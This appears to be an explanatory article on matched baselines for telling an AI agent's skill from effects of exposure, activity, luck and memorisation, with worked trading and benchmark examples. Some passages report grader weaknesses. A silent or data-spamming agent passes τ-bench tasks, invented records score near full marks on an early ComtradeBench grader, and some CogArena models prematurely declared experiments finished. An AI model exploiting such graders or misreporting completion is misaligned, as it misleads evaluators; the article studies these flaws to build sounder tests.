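# Matched Baselines: Telling an AI Agent's Skill from the Effects of Acting Often or for Long

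## What besides skill can raise an AI agent's score?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions in an environment and receives a score for the outcome. The environment may be a video game, a simulated robot, a stock market replayed from old prices, or a company's booking system. Many agents now use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to read a description of the situation and reply with an action.

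Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, the introduction to a software library of environments in which agents act, describes the usual loop. The agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a reward, a number that counts toward the score. This repeats until the end of the episode, which is one complete run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, calls an attempt at a task a trial and takes its outcome from the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent succeeds if the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what it told the customer.

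An AI agent's score can rise for reasons that have little to do with choosing its actions well. To check whether a high score reflects good choices, evaluators compare it with the score of a baseline, a reference policy (a rule for choosing actions) run on the same task. The choice of baseline matters because of these other influences on the score.

### Exposure

Exposure is how much, how often or for how long an agent stands to gain or lose, regardless of how good its choices are. The exposure effect is the part of a score that exposure alone would produce.

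A trading agent can beat the market without skill if it chooses from a favorable list of stocks. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed three periods of the US stock market for LLM agents that could buy shares in 56 large companies. An equal holding of all 56 returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, because the list holds today's large companies and leaves out those that have since shrunk. An agent that picked from it at random and stayed fully invested would, on average, have beaten the index by a wide margin. Keeping money out of stocks can also help an agent beat the market when prices fall. When the index fund lost 18.6% in 2022, all six models in the study lost less on average because they kept more than half of their money out of stocks.

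A game can award points just for lasting longer. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a simulated cart has to keep a pole upright, and the agent gets one point for every step until the pole tips too far, the cart strays too far or 500 steps have passed, so its score is the length of the episode. This is harmless in *Cart Pole* because keeping the pole up is the task, but it causes problems when a game also gives points for something else. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) lists the survival bonus among the design choices that matter when simulated robots learn to walk. A robot can collect that bonus in full by standing still without falling.

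An agent's score can also rise because it gets more attempts at each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single try and 52.9% when one success in five tries was enough. If the chance of success had been 34.4% for every task on every try, the agent would have solved about 88% of the tasks within five tries. The actual gain was smaller because some tasks were much easier for the agent than others. It solved 15.5% of the tasks on all five tries and many others on none.

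A fair comparison gives both sides the same number of attempts. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) tests SkillPlumber, a method that revises an agent's written guidance after each failure, for up to five rounds. A task counts as solved once any attempt passes. Some of those passes are luck, so the researchers also gave the agent with unrevised guidance six attempts at each of 87 tasks, as many as SkillPlumber allows for a task that keeps failing. The agent still solved eight or nine fewer tasks than with SkillPlumber, depending on the model, so extra attempts cannot explain the whole gain.

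### Returns, beta and alpha

Much of the evidence on exposure comes from trading agents and uses market terms. A return is the gain or loss over a period as a percentage of the money invested. A position is a holding in an asset. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. A trader opens a short position by selling borrowed shares and closes it by buying them back. A trader with no position is flat. Buy-and-hold means buying at the start and holding to the end. Small returns are stated in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

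Beta is a portfolio's sensitivity to the market's return, and alpha is the return left after an analyst takes out market and style exposures. In the simplest version the analyst fits a line to daily returns:

agent's return − cash return = alpha + beta × (market return − cash return) + noise

Suppose cash pays nothing, the market rises 12% in a year and an agent has a beta of 0.5. The market then accounts for a 6% return. An agent that made 8% has an alpha of about 2%, and one that made 5% has an alpha of about −1%, even though it made money. Fuller versions of this calculation add style exposures, which are leanings toward a type of share. Wang used company size, growth and momentum (a tilt toward recent winners) as well as the market.

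Separating alpha from the return due to market exposure can change how a good result is interpreted. *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (2026) does this for two kinds of neural network, an LSTM and a transformer, that traded futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date). On stock-index futures, it reports a significant alpha for the LSTM, while market exposure explained most of the transformer's return.

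Alpha is also noisy. In Wang's runs, each about a year long, its standard error was typically 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14% for its result in a single run to be distinguishable from chance. Games and booking systems have no market return to put into the equation, so tests outside finance need another way to remove the effect of exposure.

### Skill

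Skill here means using information about the situation to choose actions, so that the same amount of action taken blindly would score worse. For example, an agent might press a game's jump button 50 times in an episode. A skilled agent presses it when an obstacle is near, so its score should fall if the same 50 presses are moved to random moments. If the score doesn't fall, any 50 jumps would have done as well, even if the score is high.

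Timing skill is choosing well when to act, and selection skill is choosing well what to act on. For example, a trader with timing skill holds more shares before a rise than before a fall, while one with selection skill holds the shares that go on to do best.

In one of Wang's experiments, three language models traded nine large stocks and index funds, with and without four risk rules in their instructions. One rule was to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain. The rules raised the sum of daily returns by 9.0 percentage points on average. About half of that, 4.6 points, came from a change in exposure, the average share of money in stocks. Another 3.7 came from when the agents were in or out of stocks and 1.0 from which stocks they held, while trades at the open subtracted 0.3. The 3.7 points could reflect skill or luck in timing, and the uncertainty range for the rules'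 total effect on returns extended slightly below zero.

A fair objection to this definition is that deciding how much to hold is also a choice. If an agent held more because it correctly foresaw a good year, counting its average holding as exposure would give it no credit for that foresight. Testers have to judge how much of an agent's behaviour to treat as given, and their choice affects what a test can find.

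Evaluators can apply the definition using three kinds of baseline. A do-nothing baseline takes no discretionary action. Depending on the task, it might hold cash, leave a database unchanged or never press a button. A plain random baseline picks actions at random without copying any feature of the agent's behaviour. A matched baseline also acts at random, but it must copy chosen features of that behaviour, such as action frequency (the number of actions per unit of time), holding time (how long the agent keeps a position before closing it) or episode length.

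### Luck and the null distribution

A single comparison with a random policy is weak evidence of skill, because either side may have been lucky. Pairs of Wang's runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of a run, ended an average of 5.2 percentage points of return apart, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

Coin flips show how to account for luck. If someone claims to predict them and calls 14 out of 20 correctly, we can compare that score with those of many people who guess blindly at 20 flips each. Most of the guessers will score near 10, and few will score near 0 or 20. This spread of scores, which comes from running a baseline without skill many times, is called a null distribution. The claimant's percentile rank is the share of blind guessers who scored lower, here about 94%. The p-value is the share who did at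 least as well, about 5.8%. Researchers commonly call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%, so 14 correct calls just miss and 15, with a p-value of about 2%, would pass. A small p-value doesn't prove the claim, since about 58 of every thousand blind guessers would reach 14.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Policy-Value Audit*, did the same for an LLM agent that took positions around companies' quarterly earnings announcements. They compared it with a fixed trading rule and counted how often the agent changed the rule's position, and in which direction. They then randomly reassigned the same changes among the eligible announcements 5,000 times. The agent's result fell at the 32nd percentile, so about two thirds of the random reassignments did better. The two-sided p-value, which counts unusually bad results as well as unusually good ones, was 0.63, about double the share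 of reassignments that did worse.

The null distribution can centre above zero, or above half the calls correct. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a person who always says "heads" will get 12 out of 20 right on average with no foresight. Going long in a rising market works the same way. In the data of Chen and colleagues, the fixed rule took no position on 547 announcements, and the agent went long on 294 of them. The average return across all 547 was 67 basis points over the three days around the announcement, after adjustment for market and style exposure, so an investor who went long on a random 294 could expect about that much per trade.

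A test that checks only whether the agent gained more than zero mistakes this for skill. When the researchers simulated agents with no skill and the same mix of trades, such a test wrongly found skill in 11.6% of them, at a threshold meant to limit such errors to 5%. The matched comparison wrongly found skill in 5.3%. Collecting more data makes the first test's error worse, because it reduces the noise around the wrong value.

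### Memory and early information

An agent can also score higher by memorising answers or getting information too early, and a matched baseline detects neither. The baseline acts as much as the agent does but without the information behind the agent's choices, so an agent that has the answers will beat it wherever they came from. Information therefore counts toward skill only if it was available at the moment of decision and is of a kind the agent could also have in a new situation.

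Memorisation can raise an agent's score. A language model learns from text written before a date called its training cutoff, so if it is tested on an earlier year, it may have read how that year turned out. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's ticker (its stock-market abbreviation) and the dates of an earnings announcement, and asked which way the share would move. The model was right for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% of the 137 after it, which is within the range of guessing. In the same study, an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before its cutoff when it saw the company's name, and 1.4 when the name was hidden. After the cutoff, the version that saw names lost money.

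Hiding a share's name can change whether a model trades it. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a model on Chinese shares. When it could see the ticker, it recommended buying more of a "defensive blue-chip". It declined to trade in all 25 cases when given the same numbers under an anonymous label.

Remembering how shares moved does not always lead to profit, though. In the benchmark study, Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna recalled the 2022 moves of individual shares well (a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 is a perfect ordering), yet its forecasts were no better with the shares' real names than without them.

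A backtest, which is a trial of a strategy on past data, can give an agent information too early. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date. A headline published at 16:05 is then paired with that day's 16:00 closing price, so the strategy trades at a price set before the news existed. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data that bought after good company results and sold short after bad ones. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 6.7 when each headline was held back until its publication time and the trade was placed at the next market open. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close.

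Chen and colleagues tested whether matching prevents false findings of skill when the score includes a part of the return that was already visible when the agent decided. They simulated agents with no skill at choosing events, let them react to that part, and counted it in their score. In a test against zero, 59.2% of these agents appeared skilled, and in the matched comparison 64.8% did. Scoring only the part of the return still to come reduced the figure to zero, which was guaranteed because the simulation had put all of the false signal in the visible part.

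The two faults need separate remedies, and published studies often apply neither in full. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. None fully documented when its information became available, and 11 of the 16 to which model memory was relevant reported no procedure for it. Giving a model only dated documents controls what it reads during the test but not what it learned in training. Testing after the training cutoff reduces the risk of memory, but a drop in performance there does not prove that the model had relied on memory, because the market has also changed. Even when names are hidden, a model may still recognise a famous crash from other clues.

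## What do do-nothing and plain random baselines show?

The two simplest baselines, do-nothing and plain random, copy nothing from the agent under test. They take little compute because neither needs a model, yet developers often leave them out. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked whether the developers of ten popular agent benchmarks had reported results for a trivial agent, one that makes no real attempt at the task. Only the developers of GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, had done so, using a search engine as the trivial agent.

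### Tasks that doing nothing passes

τ-bench tests agents as customer-service staff for an airline and a retailer. The agent talks to a simulated customer, can look up and change records in a database, and must follow the company's rules. At the end a program compares the database with the state that a correct agent would have left. For some tasks it also looks for required text in the agent's replies.

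Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that stops immediately, without doing anything. It passed 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks and 6.0% of its retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than the agent that did nothing.

The tasks that a do-nothing agent passes are ones where the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, and an agent that never opens the customer's booking produces the same outcome. These tasks are reasonable to include, since a real agent has to find the booking, read the rules and turn the customer down. But the database alone doesn't show whether the agent refused or did nothing. A further check, such as whether the agent looked up the booking, would distinguish the two.

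The researchers also tried a "spamming" agent that prints all the data it can reach. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Printing data doesn't change the database, so this agent passes every task the silent agent passes. The extra 2 percentage points on airline and 3.6 on retail come from tasks that require only a short piece of text, such as the digit "4", which is bound to appear somewhere in the printout.

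Repeating the tasks does not expose either agent. The coding agent in the previous section solved less than half as many tasks when all five tries had to succeed. The silent agent passes the same tasks every time, so it still scores 38% on the airline tasks when every attempt must succeed. Requiring consistent success therefore makes the silent agent look better compared with a real agent.

A do-nothing score should not simply be subtracted from an agent's score. Of every 100 airline tasks, 38 are refusals that an agent can pass by doing nothing, and 62 require action. An agent that passes 60 tasks may have passed all 38 refusals and 22 of the rest, or no refusals and 60 of the rest. Reporting the two groups separately distinguishes these cases.

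These figures apply to the version of τ-bench that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2025. The scoring program works as its designers intended. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) replayed a successful run and got full marks, then corrupted a database change in one copy and the answer in another and got zero for both. This test starts from a run in which the agent acted, so it can miss tasks where the correct result is also the starting state, which a do-nothing run finds directly.

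The same researchers found that submissions could score much higher without skill in ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent fetches trade records page by page from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits a clean set. The original scoring program graded the form of the submission, so an empty data file with tidy accompanying notes scored 0.648 out of 1, and a set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. A script with no language model averaged 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 each for Kimi and Claude, because the software around the models handled the retries, page-turning and duplicates. When the researchers gave those jobs to the models and compared the submissions with the true records, the scores of eight models ranged from zero to 0.974.

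### What counts as doing nothing

Doing nothing to a database clearly means leaving it alone, but in trading it can mean at least two things, holding cash or keeping the opening portfolio, and these baselines can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose an agent made 5% in 2020 and lost 5% in 2022, while the index fund in Wang's benchmark study rose more than 15% in 2020 and fell more than 15% in 2022. The agent beat cash that earns no interest only in 2020, and beat an opening portfolio left in the index fund only in 2022. A report that an agent "beat doing nothing" is therefore incomplete without the agent's starting holdings.

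Doing nothing can also mean deploying no agent, which is different from deploying an agent that never acts. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the value people would get with no agent deployed as the line between help and harm. In its example, people tend to nudge a marker on a grid away from the worst square and toward the best one. Without an agent, the total reward over time averages about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the good position people had already reached and 3.7 from their later improvements. The agent's moves replace the people's in this model, so an agent that always chose "stay" would score only the 4.1. An agent that scored 6 would therefore look useful compared with the idle agent, even though people would have done better without it.

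When a business does nothing, its earlier decisions stay in force. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight simulated companies in one market for 500 days. Each starts with $500,000 in cash and some inventory. Every seven days, each company's chief executive, usually a language model, can change prices, orders, advertising, research and capacity. A company's score is its final cash plus the sale value of its remaining inventory, minus its opening value.

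The No Action policy submits an empty decision each week. Its company still sells goods at the opening prices, reorders stock automatically up to the opening targets, and pays overheads and storage, but it spends nothing on advertising or development. The researchers ran it eight times, each time replacing a different language model while the other seven stayed in the market. They did the same with a policy called Rule, which also never responds to the market but keeps a quarter of the stock and spends modestly on advertising, product development and service. The table gives each model's score minus the score of the policy that replaced it, in thousands of dollars.

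| Model | Margin over No Action | Margin over Rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +245.6 | +145.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +229.9 | +129.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +132.6 | +33.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +48.7 | −55.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +47.8 | −78.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +38.9 | −105.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −131.7 | −245.1 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −338.2 | −459.9 |

Six of the eight models beat No Action and three beat Rule. Rule beat No Action in every seat, by $99,000 to $145,000. No Action lost roughly $170,000 on average, probably in part because its reorder targets tie up money in stock. Three of the models that beat No Action still lost more than $100,000 on average in the main evaluation, so beating it is a low standard.

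The narrow margins are also uncertain. Each No Action figure comes from a single run, and all eight runs share one random seed. When the researchers repeated the markets with the same seed, DeepSeek V4 Flash's average score changed by $69,000, more than its margin over No Action. The wide margins at the top and bottom of the table are more reliable.

### Scoring between a floor and a reference

Where doing nothing is so easy to beat, evaluators can use a stronger simple policy as the floor and place the agent on a scale from that floor to a well-informed policy. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) builds such a scale for agents that order stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Ports become congested, suppliers fail and demand shifts, and the agent sees only indirect signs of these events, such as how long ships wait for a berth. The score is the total cost, so lower is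 better.

The floor is a rule that ignores all of these signs. Each week it orders enough to bring the stock, including goods on the way, up to a fixed target:

target = μL + zσ√L

Here μ is average weekly demand (20 units), L is the number of weeks to cover (4), and σ measures how much weekly demand varies (4 units). The safety factor z is 1.67 because being one unit short costs 20 times as much as storing one unit for a week. The target is about 93 units.

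The upper reference is a program that receives the same weekly readings as the agent. It uses them to update the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest option on a short menu. Deb and Krishnan call it a fair oracle because it never sees the hidden state. It does have one advantage, since it knows the true probabilities built into the simulation, while the agent gets only a description in words. The skill score is

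skill = (C_base − C_agent) / (C_base − C_orc)

where C_base is the cost of the floor, C_agent the cost of the agent and C_orc the average cost of 20 runs of the oracle. An agent that does no better than the floor scores 0, and one that matches the oracle scores 1. In one episode the floor cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The model saved $562 of a possible $2,169, a skill of 0.26.

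The formula fails when the floor is cheaper than the oracle, which happened in one of the 50 episodes. The denominator is then negative, so agents that spend more score higher. Suppose the floor costs $5,000 and the oracle $5,200. An agent that spends $4,800 beats both and gets a skill of −1, while one that spends $5,400 loses to both and gets +2. Deb and Krishnan left that episode out of their averages. They also flagged three where the gap between floor and oracle was under $700, because a small gap turns modest differences in cost into large differences in skill. As a check that needs no division, they counted the episodes in which each agent cost less than the floor.

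| Model | Average skill | Median skill | Episodes cheaper than the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the lowest average, but it beat the floor more often than not. A few very low-scoring episodes pulled its average down.

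A negative skill here means that the agent's reading of the signs, and its response to them, cost more than a fixed rule. It does not mean that the agent should have done nothing, since the floor places orders too. All four models named between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems in their written reasoning, usually within a week, so perception was not the weak point. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, recognised a two-week canal closure but responded by fixing its freight rate for four weeks, flying goods in and ordering 80 more units, when demand was about 20 units a week and 117 were already on the way. Its skill in that episode was −1.45.

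### Random play as the zero point

A random player can serve as the floor on the same kind of scale. Marklund and colleagues trace a common version to a 2015 study in which Mnih and colleagues trained an agent to play video games. Zero is the score of a player that picks actions uniformly at random, and one is a human's score:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Setting random play to 0 and human play to 1 puts games with different point systems on one scale. If random play earns 200 points and a human earns 1,200, an agent that earns 700 scores 0.5.

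Marklund and colleagues argue against using random play as a reference for harm, because its value depends heavily on the environment. In the building game Minecraft, an agent that picks random moves changes almost nothing, so the result is only slightly worse than having no agent. Elsewhere, random actions could wreck what people have built. Their objection is about defining a catastrophe, which requires a reference that means the same thing in every environment, but the problem also affects normalised scores. Suppose a system is worth 100 if left alone, 200 under human control and −900 after random actions. An agent that reduces it to 0 has destroyed everything of value, yet it scores 0.82 on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1. If doing nothing is the zero point instead, the same agent scores −1.

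Random play still has a narrower use, which is to measure how much of a score an agent can get without skill under a given marking scheme. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had agents take ten online psychology experiments through a web browser and scored them on completion, accuracy, and whether their answers showed patterns typical of people. A random agent, which pressed a randomly chosen valid key on every trial, and four language models each did ten sessions of every experiment.

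The random agent finished every session and got a perfect completion score, while the best of the four models scored 0.936. Most of the models' incomplete sessions ended because the model declared the experiment finished too early. In sessions with enough data to judge, the models scored well above the random agent on the other two measures, with 0.345 against 0.159 for accuracy and 0.490 against 0.184 for human-like patterns. The random agent can score above zero on human-like patterns because a pattern in the right direction gets half marks even when it is not statistically significant.

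The overall score weights completion at 15%, accuracy at 35% and human-like patterns at 50%, so random key presses earn about 30 points out of 100. One of the models, Qwen3-VL, averaged 26.4 over all its sessions. That is worse than chance, but a reader who took zero as the floor would credit the model with some ability. Its weakness was finishing, though, and it averaged 48.3 in the sessions with enough data. Fernandez and colleagues could see this only because they compared each part of the score with chance separately.

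### How much of the gap is activity?

In a psychology experiment, the model and the random agent both answer every trial. In many other tasks, the agent decides how often to act, so the designer of a plain random baseline has to choose how often the baseline acts. If the agent and the baseline act at different rates, their scores will differ even if their choices are equally good.

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays real trading on Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. The four episodes, all from January 2026, covered the price of Bitcoin, the temperature in New York, college football and a professional football game. Each agent started each episode with $1,000 and could trade every five minutes.

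The random agent had a one-in-ten chance of trading at each step. When it traded, it bought or sold one to three contracts in a random market, and it could never hold more than ten of any one kind. The language-model agent used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. It was instructed to be conservative, yet it traded 25 times as many contracts as the random agent. The last two columns of the table give each result per contract.

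| Episode | Random agent | Language-model agent | Random, per contract | Language model, per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | −$2.89 on 32 | −$64.79 on 1,318 | −9.0¢ | −4.9¢ |
| New York temperature | −$0.75 on 33 | +$7.49 on 234 | −2.3¢ | +3.2¢ |
| College football | +$0.62 on 3 | −$34.07 on 145 | +20.7¢ | −23.5¢ |
| Professional football | −$2.11 on 15 | −$19.25 on 380 | −14.1¢ | −5.1¢ |
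| All four | −$5.13 on 83 | −$110.62 on 2,077 | −6.2¢ | −5.3¢ |

The language model's total loss was more than 21 times the random agent's. Per contract, however, it lost slightly less, and it did better in three of the four episodes. Arora and Malpani attribute the random agent's smaller total loss mainly to how little it traded.

The figures per contract do not show that the model had skill. If each of the random agent's 83 contracts were a separate even bet, luck alone would typically move its total by about $4.50 in either direction, nearly as much as the $5.13 it lost. Contracts on the same event also win or lose together, which makes luck matter more. One run over four episodes is too little to tell whether the gap between the model's loss of 5.3 cents a contract and the random agent's 6.2 reflects anything but luck. The agents also traded on different terms. The random agent always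 traded immediately at the prices on offer, for a fee of up to 1.75 cents a contract, while the model could leave orders waiting at a quarter of that fee. Larger orders may also fill at worse prices, so the random agent's loss may not be proportional to the number of contracts it traded.

Holding cash would have beaten both agents. For someone deciding whether to let this model trade, that is the comparison that matters, and the answer is no. It does not reveal whether the model picked bad contracts or merely paid the price of trading so much. The two explanations call for different remedies, since a model that picks badly needs better forecasts and one that trades too much may only need a limit. The gap between an agent and inaction can be split in two:

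agent − nothing = (agent − equally active random agent) + (equally active random agent − nothing)

The first bracket reflects the agent's choices and the second its activity. A do-nothing baseline gives only their sum, and a plain random baseline gives neither unless its designer happens to have picked the agent's rate. If the random agent had kept losing 6.2 cents a contract over 2,077 contracts, it would have lost about $128. By this rough estimate, which rests on 83 contracts, activity would account for more than all of the model's $110.62 loss, and the model's choices would have won back about $18. A matched baseline replaces the extrapolation with random agents that trade as much as the model did.

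## How is a matched baseline built?

To build a matched baseline, the evaluator runs the agent once, records what it did, and makes many random copies of that behaviour. For a trading agent, the procedure has six steps.

1. Log each trade with its asset, direction, size, and opening and closing times.
2. Choose the features that the copies must keep, such as the number of trades and the holding times.
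3. Randomise the rest, such as the dates of the trades.
4. Charge the copies the same costs as the agent, on the same terms.
5. Score many copies, often 1,000 or more, with the measure used for the agent.
6. Find the agent's place among the copies.

For the last step, Portfolio Optimizer's *Random Portfolio Benchmarking*, a guide to such tests for investment funds, gives the p-value as

p = (n + 1) / (N + 1)

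where N is the number of copies and n is the number that did at least as well as the agent. Adding 1 to both counts the agent itself among the possible random outcomes, so p can never be zero. If 49 of 999 copies do as well as the agent, p is 5%.

The guide also asks for equal costs, a condition that the comparison in PredictionMarketBench did not meet.

The test needs data that was not used to design the agent. Robot Wealth's *Benchmarking backtest results against random strategies* (2015), a trader's account of the method, warns that a strategy tuned on a stretch of prices will beat random copies on that stretch almost every time. Portfolio Optimizer gives the example of a strategy, published in 2013, that each month moves all its money into US stocks, foreign stocks or US bonds. The strategy's Sharpe ratio (its average return above cash divided by how much its returns vary) was among the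 best that 10,000 random portfolios achieved from 1989 to 2012, but close to the middle from 2013 to October 2020. The random portfolios were only a loose match because they spread their money over all three assets, while the strategy held one at a time.

### Separating exposure from timing

A short piece of algebra explains why the copies should have the same exposure as the agent. Let p be the agent's position on a given day, with 1 for fully invested, 0 for flat and −1 for fully short. Let r be the asset's return that day. The agent earns p·r. The covariance of p and r measures whether the agent's larger positions fall on the days with better returns:

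cov(p, r) = mean[(p − mean(p)) · (r − mean(r))]

Multiplying out the brackets gives mean(p·r) − 2·mean(p)·mean(r) + mean(p)·mean(r), which simplifies to mean(p·r) − mean(p)·mean(r). Moving the last term to the other side gives

mean(p·r) = mean(p)·mean(r) + cov(p, r)

The product of the two averages is the exposure effect, which an agent would earn on average by holding the same average position regardless of what the asset was about to do. The covariance is the timing effect.

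Suppose an agent trades one asset for eight days.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return (%) | +2 | −1 | +1 | +3 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Agent | flat | flat | long | long | flat | long | flat | flat |

Without compounding, the agent's daily returns add up to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5%. Cash earned 0 and buy-and-hold 4%, so the agent beat both. It was long on three days out of eight, an average position of 0.375, and the asset's average return was 0.5% a day. Exposure accounts for 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.1875% a day, or 1.5% over the eight days, and timing accounts for the other 3.5%. Buy-and-hold has a timing effect of zero, because a position that never changes cannot covary with the asset's returns.

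The same correction can be made by subtracting the asset's average daily return from each day's return before scoring. O'Reilly's *Proof That Detrending Is Equivalent to Benchmarking Based on Position Bias*, an extract from a book on technical analysis, shows that this gives the same result as subtracting the expected return of a random system with the same mix of long and short positions from the strategy's return. In the example, the agent's three daily returns become +0.5%, +2.5% and +0.5%, which add up to 3.5%.

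*Where Do Alphas Come From?* (Lo, 2008) extends the split to portfolios of many assets. A portfolio's expected return is the average of the assets' expected returns, weighted by how much the manager typically holds of each, plus the sum of the covariances between each asset's weight and its return. Hedge funds earn both parts, but Lo argues that only the covariance part justifies their high fees.

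The algebra gives the size of the timing effect but not how easily luck could produce it. It also ignores trading costs and does not apply to scores that are not sums of daily returns, such as a Sharpe ratio or the largest fall from a peak. Random copies solve these problems because an evaluator can score each one in full and see how widely the scores spread. Most of the constructions below replay the copies against a fixed record of prices, so they assume that the agent's own trades did not move the market.

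### Moving the agent's own trades

A circular shift moves the agent's whole schedule of positions later by a fixed number of days. Positions pushed past the end wrap around to the beginning. The eight-day example has eight possible shifts, including the original.

| Shift (days) | Days long | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the agent) | 3, 4, 6 | 5% |
| 1 | 4, 5, 7 | 0% |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 0% |
| 3 | 6, 7, 1 | 2% |
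| 4 | 7, 8, 2 | −1% |
| 5 | 8, 1, 3 | 4% |
| 6 | 1, 2, 4 | 4% |
| 7 | 2, 3, 5 | −2% |

The average is 1.5%, exactly the exposure effect, because over the eight shifts each day's return is paired once with each of the agent's daily positions. The agent ranks first of eight, so p = 1/8 = 0.125. This is the lowest p-value that eight shifts can give, and a p-value below 5% requires more than 20 shifts.

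A circular shift keeps the number of trades, the holding times and the gaps between trades, except where the end of the period joins the beginning. The five-day shift splits the agent's two-day trade between days 8 and 1, which adds another round of trading costs. Long holding times cause a larger problem. If an agent holds each position for 60 days, a one-day shift leaves 59 of the 60 days in place, and the copy scores almost the same as the agent. A year of about 250 trading days then gives far fewer than 250 independent comparisons.

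An evaluator can instead treat each trade as a block and place the blocks on random dates. Robot Wealth did this for currency strategies, comparing each strategy with 5,000 random copies that kept its number of trades in each direction and its average holding time. One strategy had made 114 long trades and no short ones between the British pound and the Japanese yen, so each copy made 114 long trades at random dates and closed each one after four days. A stricter version would keep each trade's original length, since a strategy that mixes one-day and seven-day trades can also average four days.

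In a follow-up post, Robot Wealth (2015) reports that a strategy trading the pound against the US dollar beat 92.5% of its copies. The trader left it out of his live portfolio, partly because its total gains were only 1.2 times its total losses. He accepted another strategy that beat 96% of its copies, and took this to mean he was 96% certain that its performance was not just due to being in the right market at the right time. The percentile alone does not give the probability that a strategy has skill, which also depends on how many of the strategies a trader tries have any.

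The simplest method is to draw the same number of days at random, ignoring how the agent grouped them. The table applies all three methods to the eight-day example, counting the agent's own schedule among the possible copies.

| How the copies are made | Possible copies | Average return | Copies earning 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the whole schedule | 8 | 1.50% | 1 (12.5%) |
| Re-place the two trades, at least a day apart | 30 | 1.23% | 3 (10.0%) |
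| Draw any three days | 56 | 1.50% | 6 (10.7%) |

The p-values are similar, but the re-placed trades earn 1.23% on average instead of 1.5%. Blocks of days fit less easily at the edges of the period, so day 1, with its 2% gain, appears in only 10 of the 30 copies, while day 2, with its loss, appears in 13. This distortion shrinks as the test gets longer.

Drawing single days distorts the comparison more in a longer test. Suppose an agent makes three ten-day trades in 100 days. Thirty days drawn at random form about 21 separate trades on average. If each purchase and each sale costs 0.1%, the agent pays 0.6% and a typical copy pays about 4.3%. The agent would then beat its copies by nearly four percentage points with no skill at timing.

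When an agent holds several assets at once, its matched copies should also keep all of a day's trades together when moving them to other dates. Copies that scatter one day's trades over many dates spread their risk more than the agent did, so their scores cluster too tightly and the agent's result looks more unusual than it is. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month record of two fleets of trading agents, describes a similar problem. Positions opened on the same day share the same market move, and counting them separately made the uncertainty ranges about 2.5 times too narrow, so the paper counts each market day, rather than each trade, as one piece of evidence.

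### Random entry and exit

An evaluator can also write a random trader that copies the agent's habits without reusing its trades. The usual rule is to take the agent's mean holding time D from the log and have the trader change its position each day with probability 1/D. If D is ten days, an open position has a one-in-ten chance of closing each day and lasts ten days on average. About one position in ten closes after a single day, and about 35% last longer than ten.

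Chen and Kawashima (2025), in *Adaptive Alpha Weighting with PPO*, used this rule to test a trading agent on ten stocks. A language model from DeepSeek wrote 50 trading formulas, and the agent learned how much weight to give each one through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method of training by trial and error. They trained the agent on the first 80% of prices from February 2016 to May 2024, tested it on the rest, and averaged its results over ten runs. They simulated the random baseline 1,000 times, using the agent's mean holding time for each stock. They then compared the agent with the baseline using a Diebold–Mariano test, which here checks whether the average difference between two strategies' daily returns is zero.

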